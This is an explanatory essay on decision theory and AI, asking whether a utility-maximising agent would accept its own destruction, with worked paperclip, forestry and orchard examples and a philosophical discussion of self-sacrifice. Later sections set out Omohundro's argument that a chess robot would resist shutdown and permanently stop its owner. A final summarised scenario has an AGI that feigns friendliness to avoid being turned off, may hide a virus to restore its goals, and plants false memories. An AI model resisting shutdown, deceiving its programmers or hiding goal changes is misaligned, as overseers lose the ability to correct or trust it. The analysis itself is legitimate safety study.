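# Would a utility-maximising agent accept its own destruction? Death as a form of self-modification

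## Utility, outcomes and the death of an agent

In decision theory, a utility-maximising agent is anything, such as a person, a company or a computer program, that ranks possible outcomes and takes the action with the best expected result. The definition does not require the agent to value its own survival, so whether it would accept its own destruction depends on which outcomes it ranks highly and what it expects to happen after it is gone.

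Suppose a paperclip-making machine ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips the world ends up with. If it keeps running, it will make 1,000 more before its parts wear out. A button next to it would melt the machine down and feed the metal to an automatic stamping line, which would make 1,500. The machine cannot get the 1,500 and survive.

Whether the machine would press the button is mostly a matter of calculation. Two other questions depend on definitions that researchers dispute. The first is whether a machine that presses the button has modified itself, as it would by rewriting its own program, or has done something of another kind. The second is what "the machine" refers to: the metal, the program, the goal, or only the thing that made one decision at one moment.

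### Outcomes, utilities and a small calculation

An outcome is a complete way the world could go, including what happens after the agent is gone. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this as

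EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where A is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which this sum is largest.

Suppose the machine's utility is the number of further paperclips made, and the stamping line works with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams and makes nothing. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 1,000. Pressing it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 0 = 1,350, so the machine presses it. If the line worked with probability 0.6, pressing would have an expected utility of only 900, and the machine would carry on bending wire. The two options are equal when the probability is two-thirds. The machine's death enters the calculation only as the loss of the 1,000 paperclips it would have made.

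The best choice can depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities, as well as on their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry with the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4.

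The unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. The entry *utility function* on the discussion site LessWrong explains that doubling every utility, or adding five to all of them, doesn't change any choice. Assigning zero to "the agent no longer exists" therefore doesn't make that outcome neutral. Whether an agent should avoid it depends on the utilities of the other outcomes.

### Utility without anyone to enjoy it

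Most decision theorists now use "utility" as a measure of preference, so one outcome has more utility for an agent than another if the agent prefers it. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used the word for pleasure or happiness. A common objection to the machine's choice is that it gains nothing from the extra paperclips, since it will not be there to see them. This objection relies on the older meaning, because a melted machine has no pleasure or happiness.

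On this reading, utility describes how strongly an agent pursues one outcome compared with others, and is not a reward the agent collects afterwards. An agent that pursues chocolate ice cream does not do so to obtain utility. The paperclip machine compares two futures while it is still running and acts on the comparison. Its absence from one of those futures is a fact about that future, like the number of paperclips in it.

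Humans can have preferences like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who would rather sacrifice his own life than let his child die, a preference that is consistent with expected utility theory. The same entry reports the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to describe each person with several preference rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that also includes sympathy (the pain of watching another suffer), and one for commitments that may conflict with self-interest even in the broad sense. The father's sympathy is still partly about his own grief, which would end with his life, while a commitment to the child's survival need not be about him at all.

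This suggests dividing utility functions by whether their values depend on what happens to the agent itself, such as its survival or its experiences. Those that do are self-referring. The original machine's utility function is not, because it concerns only the world. If a second machine with the same mechanics ranked outcomes by the number of hours it stayed switched on, no quantity of paperclips would get it to press the button.

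Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a world-directed agent in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each with a state, and define the agent's utility as the sum of the values of those states at the end of the history. The agent's last action must be to halt. Its own condition affects its utility only if the value assigned to some region depends on it.

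Mixed cases are easy to construct. If the paperclip machine gets one point per paperclip and a bonus of 400 for surviving intact, surviving is worth 1,400 points and pressing is worth 1,350, so the machine refuses to press. Any bonus above 350 reverses the choice, so a fairly modest concern for itself is enough.

An observer usually could not tell these machines apart. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a system that cares only about paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself, provided it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer of them. It will step out of the way of a falling hammer just as the second machine will. The button helps tell them apart because it removes that condition. According to LessWrong's entry *paperclip maximizer*, when such an agent has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more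 paperclips. The entry adds that the agent would not replace its own goal, since a machine with another goal would make fewer paperclips. By the same rule, the agent would accept its own destruction if it expected that to lead to more paperclips.

It also follows that whether an expected-utility maximiser would accept its own destruction depends on its utility function. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) makes the general point that any behaviour can be described as maximising utility, by assigning positive utility to each thing the agent does and zero to everything else. In this thin sense, a machine that accepts its destruction and one that refuses can both be maximisers. The theory therefore yields predictions about death only when combined with an independent account of what the agent values.

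### Actions, percepts and policies

So far the machine has made one choice. Most formal work on artificial agents describes a long series of choices as a repeating cycle. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment sends back a percept, which is whatever the agent observes, often together with a number called a reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts up to a given time.

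A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has done and perceived so far to its next action. "Bend wire until the button lights up, then press it" is a simple policy. A policy covers histories that may never occur, so the machine can have a policy about the button even if nobody ever installs it. Choosing well over time means following the policy with the highest expected utility.

The best-known idealised agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each a weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its utility function is self-referring because it counts only the rewards AIXI receives.

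Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example of what this implies. In their "perilous" environment, an agent can choose action 1, which brings a reward of 1, or action 2, which brings a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, its chance of still receiving rewards also halves at every step, so that policy is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the agent does better with action 1. Again, the sum contains no separate penalty for ending; the agent loses only the rewards it would have gone on to receive.

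A history consists of the agent's own actions and percepts, so it ends when the agent does, while an outcome, as defined above, continues. The paperclip machine will never perceive the 1,500 paperclips from the stamping line. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions over whole histories, and point out that treating the end of a history as death requires assigning utilities to histories of finite length. For the paperclip machine, the utility of the history that ends with the button would have to account for everything expected to happen afterwards. Someone has to set that utility, because the agent can never learn it from experience.

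### Outside the world and inside it

The cycle of actions and percepts separates the agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems this separation causes, illustrates them with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy acts in real life, as part of the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff as the rest of it.

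AIXI resembles Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI evaluates an action by working forward through the steps that follow, up to some horizon, and assuming that it will choose the best available action at each step. If it evaluated the paperclip machine's button, it would therefore assume that it could still choose actions after the melting. The closest it can come to representing its own death is a hypothesis in which percepts stop arriving.

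According to the Alignment Forum's entry *anvil problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concluded that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot conceive that an outside event might change its own computation. It would destroy itself without preferring to be destroyed. The same entry mentions that redefining how AIXI acts after moves it would not itself have chosen might fix this, but AIXI still could not be one of the objects in its own model of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a technical reason why such models fail: AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers possible, so it already rules out any environment that contains another AIXI.

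An agent inside its world, like Emmy, can represent the possibility that an anvil kills it, but has more trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently. Emmy's action is one more fact about the world, and if she knows herself well enough she may be able to predict it. Suppose she is certain that she will not press the button. The probability of an outcome given that she presses is usually defined as the probability that both happen divided by the probability that she presses. Since the latter is zero, the result is undefined. A model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring makes the agent even more fully a part of its world, as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

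Causal decision theory is one account of the probabilities in the expected-utility formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that it evaluates an act by what the act would cause, not by what it is merely a sign of. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the open box. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because the choice can no longer affect what they hold. Nobody has predicted the paperclip machine's choice, so the causal and evidential calculations give the same result at the button.

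### How far real agents fit the model

Expected-utility maximisation is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but it has difficulty with infinite value, goods that are difficult to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

It is also disputed whether advanced AI systems will come close to maximising expected utility. The usual argument that they will is that capable systems will avoid being exploited for a sure loss, and an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to carrots and carrots to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up where it began, three pennies poorer.

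Bales rejects this. No such argument supports continuity, one of the axioms that the mathematics needs. An agent that violates it may pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but it does not accept a certain loss. Full immunity to exploitation may also not be worth pursuing, because exact calculation over a detailed picture of the world is intractable and a weakness that nobody is in a position to exploit does little harm. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets.

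Bales accepts the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems some way towards the ideal. He also suggests that a system's goals may matter more than whether it fits the formalism. This seems right in the button case. A machine that compared quantities only roughly would still press the button to get 1,500 paperclips rather than 1,000 if paperclips were its goal, and would still refuse if its goal were to stay switched on.

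## An agent that values only what happens after its death

One example is a forestry machine that works alone on a large estate, planting and tending trees, and has a switch that destroys it. Its utility function is after-death-only, which means that the utility of an outcome depends only on what happens after the machine's death. Events during its working life matter only through their effects on what happens afterwards.

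Whether the agent would destroy itself immediately depends on what counts as "what happens after its death". The phrase has three natural readings, and they give different answers. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### From the utility function to the switch

The argument that such an agent would accept its own destruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The utility function has no term for the agent's life. Being alive earns nothing in itself, and being dead costs nothing in itself.
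2. Death is an event with consequences. The world goes on afterwards, and the agent can estimate how, as it can for any other action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.
4. So the agent accepts destruction exactly when destruction leads to a better expected outcome than anything else it could do.

The third premise is true of every expected-utility maximiser, including one that values staying switched on above all else. That agent, though, would accept death only if the benefits outweighed the loss of its own life. The first premise removes that loss from the calculation. The forestry machine may still have good reasons to stay alive, but only because it can't plant trees if it is wrecked.

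The second premise fails for some agents. AIXI, for example, can't represent a world that continues without it. The argument therefore covers only agents that represent the world as continuing after their own destruction.

"Anything else it could do" includes dying later with better information. Suppose the owner of the estate has promised to plant 1,000 trees once the machine is gone, and the machine thinks there is an even chance that the owner will keep the promise. Destruction then has an expected utility of 500 trees. If the machine would otherwise leave 400 trees behind when it wears out, destruction is better. But suppose it can first find out whether the owner is reliable, though the work involved means planting 10 fewer trees. Half the time it will learn that the owner is reliable and destroy itself for 1,000 trees. The other half it will carry on and leave 400. The average is 700,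 or 690 after subtracting the 10 trees, so the machine should find out first. Because death is irreversible, even an agent that places no value on its own life has a reason to gather information before accepting it.

### The objection that it will not be there to benefit

One could object that the paperclip machine gains nothing from paperclips it will never see, and the same objection applies to the forestry machine and its trees. Reading utility as preference answers part of it, but the objection may also rest on psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately pursue everything for their own benefit. If this were true of all possible agents, none could have a utility function that values only what happens after its death.

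The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of egoism considers a soldier who throws himself onto a grenade to save others. Under a trivial version of psychological egoism, his act is selfish because he did what he most desired. But a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade to save himself also does what he most desires. Most people think the second soldier is much more selfish, and the trivial version cannot explain why. Whether an act is selfish depends on what the person desires, not on whose desire it is.

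*Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* (Moran, 2025) re-examines a related argument by the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. Butler observed that people usually enjoy getting something because they already wanted it. A mother is pleased by her daughter's success because she wanted her daughter to succeed, and it would be odd to say that she wanted only the pleasure. If the mother dies before she hears the news, she misses the pleasure, but what she wanted has still happened.

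The preference is also intelligible even though the machine will never find out whether its plan worked. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. The wish makes sense, and the stranger's recovery fulfils it. As the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2011) points out in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, satisfying a desire in this sense requires only that what one wants happens, not that one feels satisfied.

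Parfit thought it implausible that the stranger's recovery makes one's own life go better, and his objection has some merit here. Appel (2021), in *Three Papers in Ethics*, lists four views of when a satisfied desire benefits the person who has it: at the time of the desire, at the time of the desired event, at whichever of these is later, or only when the two coincide. The machine's desires all exist before its death, and everything it desires happens afterwards. On the first view, the machine benefits while it is still working, before the relevant trees have grown. On the second and third, it benefits when it no longer exists. On the fourth, which Appel finds plausible, it never benefits.

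On this last view, the machine would not benefit from dying, as the objection says, but it would not benefit from staying alive either. The lack of benefit therefore gives it no reason to prefer one to the other, but its preferences about the trees still give it one.

### If only the world after a fixed date counts

Suppose the machine's parts will certainly wear out within 50 years, and its utility is the number of trees standing after year 50. It plants 10 trees a year. If it works to the end, it leaves 500 trees, and if it destroys itself after 20 years, it leaves 200. The counted period starts after year 50 whenever the machine dies, so dying early only reduces the time it has to plant. The machine will therefore look after itself for as long as it can.

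That can change if death itself produces something the machine values. Suppose a scrap dealer makes a one-time offer for the machine in year 20, and the money would pay for 400 trees. The machine has only 300 trees left to plant, so it accepts. It would refuse the same offer in year 5, with 450 trees still to plant, and would be indifferent in year 10, with 400 left.

If the dealer leaves the offer open, the machine waits. Scrapping it after n years gives 10n + 400 trees, which is largest when n is as large as possible, so the machine goes to the dealer just before year 50. It does better still to go early if the money pays for something that works faster than it does. With a crew that plants 15 trees a year from the day the machine dies, the total is

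10n + 15(50 − n) = 750 − 5n

and the machine should go at once. If the crew plants only 8 trees a year, the total is 400 + 2n and the machine should stay to the end.

This utility function does not refer to the machine's death. It counts the trees standing after year 50, even if the machine unexpectedly lasts until year 60. That period is "after its death" only because the machine expects to be gone by then. Someone who saves for great-grandchildren they will never meet has preferences of this kind. We wouldn't expect those preferences to make them want to die sooner, since they have a reason to keep working towards a distant pay-off.

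### If only the moment of death counts

On another reading, the machine's utility depends only on the state of the world at the moment it dies. A fire a week later would not change its utility. Such a machine might plant the estate with saplings too close together to survive the summer, provided it destroyed itself in the spring.

Assume now that the machine never wears out. If it adds 10 trees each year and dies after n years, its utility is 10n, so dying a year later would always be better by 10 trees. But if it never dies, there is no moment of death and its utility is zero, which makes never dying the worst plan of all. An expected-utility maximiser by definition takes the best available action, but here there is no best plan, so the definition doesn't determine what the machine should do.

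Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle with the same structure, which the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Good wine normally improves for some years and then spoils, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when to drink it, since any date is too early and waiting forever means never drinking it.

The difficulty remains even if the machine's score has an upper limit. Suppose the estate has a limited area and each year the machine plants half of the land that is still bare. Trees cover 50% of the estate after one year, 75% after two, 87.5% after three, and so on, never reaching 100%. The machine still has no best plan, because each extra year it waits before dying brings its score closer to 100%, but waiting forever drops the score to zero.

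Deciding one year at a time doesn't help. Each December the machine can compare dying now with working one more year and dying then. Working the extra year always looks better, so the machine never dies and ends up with nothing. Barrett and Arntzenius describe a similar problem in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, in which an agent that takes the most profitable option in each of infinitely many deals finishes with less than an agent that always takes the least profitable one.

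A short essay, *An optimal stopping paradox*, considers several ways out of a problem like this:

- **A finite lifetime.** If the agent must stop by some date, it will procrastinate until the very end. A machine that can run for 80 years will destroy itself in year 80 and leave 800 trees. The essay's objection is that the answer does not settle down to any reasonable waiting time as the lifetime gets longer.
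- **Keeping to an earlier decision.** The machine could decide at the start to die in year 1,000 and then do so, even though another year would look better when the time came. The essay finds some sense in this but suspects that it only hides the inconsistency. It would at least secure 10,000 trees. The choice of year is still arbitrary, since year 1,001 would have been better.
- **Accepting procrastination as rational.** The essay rejects this, because a strategy that guarantees a reward of zero is hard to call rational.

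A risk of accidental death also solves the problem. Suppose that at the end of every year, after the machine has planted its 10 trees, there is a 15% chance that a falling trunk crushes it. If it never throws the switch, it will work for an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, years and leave about 67 trees. Any plan to throw the switch in a particular year gives a lower average, because it cuts short the cases in which the machine would have lasted longer. A best plan now exists, which is never to throw the switch, even though the machine's utility depends entirely on the moment of its death.

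Discounting has the opposite effect. Suppose that each year of delay reduces the value of the final result by 15%, so that the yearly discount factor is 0.85. The utility of dying after n years is then

10n × 0.85ⁿ

which comes to about 22.2 for year 5, 22.6 for year 6 and 22.4 for year 7. The machine should die in year 6. In the early years one more season adds a large fraction to a small wood, and this outweighs the 15% loss. By year 6 another 10 trees would add only a sixth, which is no longer enough. The machine also has no reason to change its mind when the time comes. At the end of year 5 it compares 50 trees now with 60 discounted to 51, and waits. At the end of year 6 it compares 60 trees now with 70 discounted to 59.5, and throws the switch.

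The discount may reflect impatience or a risk to the trees. If each year brings a 15% chance of a fire that ruins the estate for good, the expected number of trees follows the same formula, and the machine destroys itself in year 6. The same yearly risk to the machine, rather than the trees, gives it no reason to do so.

### If every year after death counts

The remaining reading adds up everything that happens after the machine's death. Suppose the estate is an orchard, and the machine's utility is the total harvest, in tonnes, of all the years from its death until year 100. The orchard yields 60 tonnes a year at the start, and each year of the machine's work raises the yearly yield permanently by 1 tonne. If the machine dies after n years, the yield is 60 + n and there are 100 − n years left to count, so its utility is

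(60 + n)(100 − n)

This total is highest at n = 20, when the machine leaves an orchard that yields 80 tonnes a year for 80 years, or 6,400 tonnes. Each extra year of work adds a tonne to every remaining harvest but leaves one fewer harvest after the machine's death. The added tonnes outweigh the lost harvest only until year 20.

If the orchard yields 100 tonnes a year at the start, the total becomes (100 + n)(100 − n), or 10,000 − n². Every year of work then lowers the total, so the machine should destroy itself at once.

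| Years worked before death | Total if the yield starts at 60 | Total if the yield starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 6,300 | 9,900 |
| 20 | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| 30 | 6,300 | 9,100 |
| 50 | 5,500 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, let y be the starting yearly yield, g the amount that each year of work adds to it, and H the last year that counts. The best time to die is after (H − y/g)/2 years, unless y is at least g × H. In that case, the orchard already yields at least as much per year as the machine could add by working for the whole period, and it is best to die immediately.

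This is the reading on which the machine most plausibly wants to die, because harvests during its lifetime don't count and its total can start to grow only after its death. Valuing the harvests after its death wouldn't be enough to make it willing to die. An ordinary agent that valued every harvest up to year 100 would value those too, but it would never throw the switch, because another year of work would improve later harvests without reducing any other harvest. Starting from 60 tonnes, dying at once would give it 6,000 tonnes, while working for the full century would give it 10,950.

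The result also depends on which harvest counts as zero utility for a single year. Adding a constant to the utility of every complete outcome changes no choice, but adding a constant to the value of every year does, because the date of death determines how many years count. If the machine counts only the part of each harvest above the original 60 tonnes, its utility is n(100 − n), and it should die after 50 years instead of 20. If it instead measures each harvest against a target of 200 tonnes and counts any shortfall as a loss, every year after its death lowers the total, so it should stay alive until year 100, when nothing is left to count. An agent that values only what happens after its death will therefore try to stay alive through the coming years if it regards them as bad. In all three cases, the machine prefers a bigger harvest to a smaller one in any given year.

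Without the cut-off at year 100, the total would be infinite whenever the machine died, so the machine could not compare one date with another. A discount factor makes the totals finite and therefore comparable. If the yield starts at 60 and the discount factor is 0.99, making each year worth 1% less than the one before, the machine should die after about 40 years. With a factor of 0.85, it should die at once.

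### Whether such a death is a sacrifice

A machine that destroys itself after 20 years for the sake of later harvests looks a little like the soldier on the grenade, and both deaths seem like sacrifices. Whether they are depends on how an agent's preferences relate to its welfare, meaning how well its life goes for the agent itself.

Many philosophers have held that a person's welfare consists in getting what they would most want if they were fully informed. Mark Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that this theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. But a voluntary act is what the agent most wants to do, and if it is also informed, then on this theory it is in the agent's interest.

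Overvold's example is a father who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so after careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons get their education and have happy lives. Heathwood adds that the father knew when he chose that he would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, with some periods of guilt that he would have got over. It seems obvious that the father gave up something of great value to him, but he gave up nothing if the life that is best for him is by definition the one he most wants.

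The argument applies to expected-utility maximisers because a maximiser always acts on its strongest preference. If utility were welfare, every maximiser would be acting in its own interest, even when its choice killed it. The argument also covers people who act from duty rather than desire, because Overvold used "want" for any motive, including a sense of duty. A utility function also covers any motive.

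Overvold's own solution was to restrict which desires count towards self-interest. A desire counts only if its outcome logically cannot obtain at a time when the agent doesn't exist. The father's desire to enjoy his old age counts, because he must exist to enjoy it, but his desire that his sons graduate doesn't, because they can graduate without him. His death is therefore against his interest, even though it is what he most wants.

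Everything the forestry machine values happens after it stops existing. So under the restriction, none of its desires bears on its self-interest, and no death could be a sacrifice for it.

Critics have found the restriction both too narrow and too broad. Heathwood thinks it is too narrow, because if what someone most wants tonight is for their team to win, and it does, the evening has gone well for them in at least that respect. Jacob Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, repeats an objection that it is too broad. People can't do their duty unless they exist, so the restriction treats their desire to do their duty as part of their own interest, even when the duty is ruinous for them. Barrett suggests asking for whose sake a person desires something. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and her winning contributes to his welfare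 only in the second case. The machine wants a large harvest, but not for the machine's own sake, so it has no welfare to lose on this account either.

Heathwood argues that no restriction is needed. On the theory Overvold attacked, the best life for a person is the one they now prefer as a whole. Heathwood instead judges each life by the desires the person has during it, weighing the number and strength of those that are satisfied against those that aren't. The father's short life satisfies one very strong desire, while the long life satisfies desires over decades, many of which he hasn't formed yet. The long life can therefore be better for him even though he prefers the short one.

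This reply requires that someone can knowingly prefer a life in which her desires are less well satisfied. In Heathwood's example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence and wants to, while everyone else is miserable. In the second, everyone else flourishes while she toils, but she wishes she didn't have to and no longer wants others to flourish. The first life contains far more satisfied desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

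The reply works best when a sacrifice takes away a person's future. It is less convincing in Heathwood's own example of Alice, who badly wants to go dancing but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than she wants to dance, it may seem that she is getting what she wants. Heathwood answers that whether she made a sacrifice depends on what she would have wanted at the disco, where she might have formed and satisfied many new desires. If she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood thinks she made no sacrifice. Appel agrees that volunteering was in her best interests but still thinks she acted self-sacrificially.

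Heathwood's method, like Overvold's restriction, implies that the forestry machine loses nothing by dying at the time that brings the best harvests, but for a different reason. An early death deprives the father of a future full of desires, while the machine will never have any desire except about what follows its death. If harvests after its death can satisfy that desire in a way that counts towards its welfare, the death that brings the best harvests is also the best one for the machine. If only harvests during its life could count, no life it might lead would contain any satisfaction, so the timing of its death would make no difference to its welfare.

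Connie Rosati, in a 2009 article that Appel quotes at length, disputes the idea that self-sacrifice must leave a person worse off overall. She proposes "to put the self back into the sacrifice" (quoted by Carbonell). On her account, people sacrifice themselves when they give up a part of their own good that is also a part of who they are, out of regard for someone or something else. Typical cases are sacrifices of life, limb and love. The "self" includes the body and the projects, activities and relationships around which a person arranges their life. The father sacrifices himself because he gives up his life and everything in it for his sons, whether his overall welfare goes up or down.

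This separates two questions that Overvold had linked, but Appel argues that it leaves out too much. Alice gives up only one night of dancing, which is hardly part of who she is. Appel also describes a graduate student with almost no income who gives her life savings to famine relief. She seems to sacrifice a great deal, but her savings need not be part of her identity either.

Appel instead defines a self-sacrificing agent as one that had a selfless motive and weighed costs to itself that were greater than any self-interested benefits that also motivated it. In 2018, Mamoudou Gassama, a recent immigrant from Mali, climbed the outside of a building in Paris to rescue a child hanging from a fourth-floor balcony. The French president later granted him citizenship. The rescue may have been the best thing that ever happened to him, but it was still self-sacrificial because he acted for the child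 and accepted a serious risk to himself.

The forestry machine meets the first condition, since it acts for the harvest, but not the second, because it never counted its own destruction as a loss. Rosati's account probably gives the same result. The machine loses its body, but it is hard to see how its body or its continued operation could be part of its good if it values neither.

A maximiser can sacrifice itself if it values its own life but values something else more. If the paperclip machine's bonus for surviving is only 200 points, staying alive is worth 1,200 points and pressing the button 1,350, so it still presses. The survival bonus is the only part of its utility that requires it to exist, so on Overvold's restricted account, leaving the button alone is in its self-interest. By pressing the button, the machine knowingly gives up something it values for itself and maximises expected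 utility.

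## Survival as a means to other ends

Most agents that anyone would want to build have goals that aren't about whether they live or die. According to a well-known argument, nearly all of them would try to stay alive anyway, because an agent can't do anything more to achieve its goal once it no longer exists.

### The chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it, and lists self-protection among the drives. The example in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, is a robot that plays chess:

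1. The robot's utility is higher the more chess it plays and wins.
2. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess.
3. So being turned off has very low utility for the robot, and it will act to prevent this.

The robot does not need a programmed fear of death to protect itself, and its utility function gives no negative weight to harming people. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concludes that if the robot expected its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it would look for a way to stop the owner permanently. It would also store its data in several places and defend itself against intruders. The same reasoning applies to a shutdown procedure in the agent's own code. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* points out that a paperclip maker that understood its code would not want that procedure to run, because there would then be fewer paperclips.

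The argument tacitly assumes that no available death does more for the goal than continued work. Step 2 is about the chess that this robot will play, but step 3 follows only if the robot's absence also makes the whole outcome worse, including whatever other players, machines and people do once it has gone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares state this condition in their version of the argument.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, accepts that the drives don't apply to "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems. That may be true, but the premise can also fail for an agent with an ordinary goal like making paperclips.

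### Deaths that serve the goal better

The simplest case is a better successor. Suppose a paperclip machine that stays in service will make 1,000 more paperclips with probability 0.9, and will otherwise break down before making any. Its owner could instead use its parts to build a new model, which would make 1,500 with probability 0.7 and otherwise none. The expected totals are

0.9 × 1,000 = 900 if the machine survives

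0.7 × 1,500 = 1,050 if the successor replaces it

so the machine should let the owner take it apart. Making it more reliable would not change this, since even a machine that was certain to survive would make only 1,000.

The machine faces this choice only because the two machines need the same parts. With enough parts for both, the old machine could keep working beside the new one, and the expected total would be 1,950. A better successor therefore makes death worthwhile only if the old machine is using parts, power or space that the successor would use better.

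Omohundro adds that an agent can protect its goal by making copies of itself or building other agents to pursue it, so that losing any one of them matters less. But each will usually still want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. In the example, the successor's 0.7 might be the product of a 0.875 chance that it works and a 0.8 chance that it has the goal of making paperclips. If the old machine's confidence in the successor's goal fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the successor would be worth only about 788 paperclips, and the old machine should refuse to be replaced. The two options are equally good when that confidence is about 0.69.

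Whether the chess robot can accept replacement also depends on the exact wording of its goal. If it values good chess being played, it can accept replacement by a stronger player. If it values only its own wins, its utility function is self-referring, and a successor's wins have no value to it unless the successor counts as the same robot.

The agent's own body may also be the last raw material. Suppose the paperclip machine contains enough steel for 200 paperclips, which a separate press could make. While there is wire on the shelf, the machine can produce more paperclips by staying intact. Once the wire has run out and no more will ever come, the only way to add paperclips is to melt the machine. If there is some chance of another delivery and waiting loses nothing, the machine should wait, because it can still melt itself later.

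Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent will tend to use the resources of any region whose condition it doesn't value in itself, as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so. A paperclip maker doesn't value its own steel in itself, so its body seems to be such a region. Their model doesn't quite cover this case because it keeps the agent separate from the regions it acts on, and they acknowledge that a better model would treat the agent as part of its environment.

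An agent can also be paid to die, as when the forestry machine sold itself for scrap. But such a bargain is hard to make. Suppose a neighbour wants the paperclip machine's floor space and offers 1,500 paperclips if it shuts down forever. If the neighbour pays first, the machine already has the 1,500 and can expect 900 more by staying on, so it should break its promise. A neighbour who foresees this won't pay first. If the neighbour promises to pay afterwards, the machine won't be there to enforce the promise, so it should accept only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 60%.

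*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) analyses promises that fail for this reason. An agent may have no motive to keep its word once the other side has acted. Such an agent would do better if it could visibly change its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly reduce its utility. The paperclip machine could get the same result with a timer that it could not stop. It would start the timer, show it to the neighbour and collect the paperclips before the time ran out.

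### Dying to avoid becoming something worse

An agent may also expect its goals to change. Miller and colleagues describe an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at first cares only about the number of paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. Promising to look after them would not help, since they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its utility function, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. Later it changes the function again, giving one-third of the weight each to paperclips, the programmers and human flourishing.

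The AGI eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It then begins to worry about what its earlier self might have done. That earlier self would have gained most by keeping its old goals and only pretending to be friendly until it was powerful enough. The AGI knows that this didn't happen, but its earlier self might have done almost as well by secretly arranging for the old utility function to return later, perhaps through a hidden virus. The AGI has no memory of doing this, but its earlier self could have planted false memories, so it uses a lot of computing power to search for such a virus. It also briefly considers destroying itself, because turning back into a paperclip maximiser would be bad by its current goals, but decides against it because the odds of reversion are too low.

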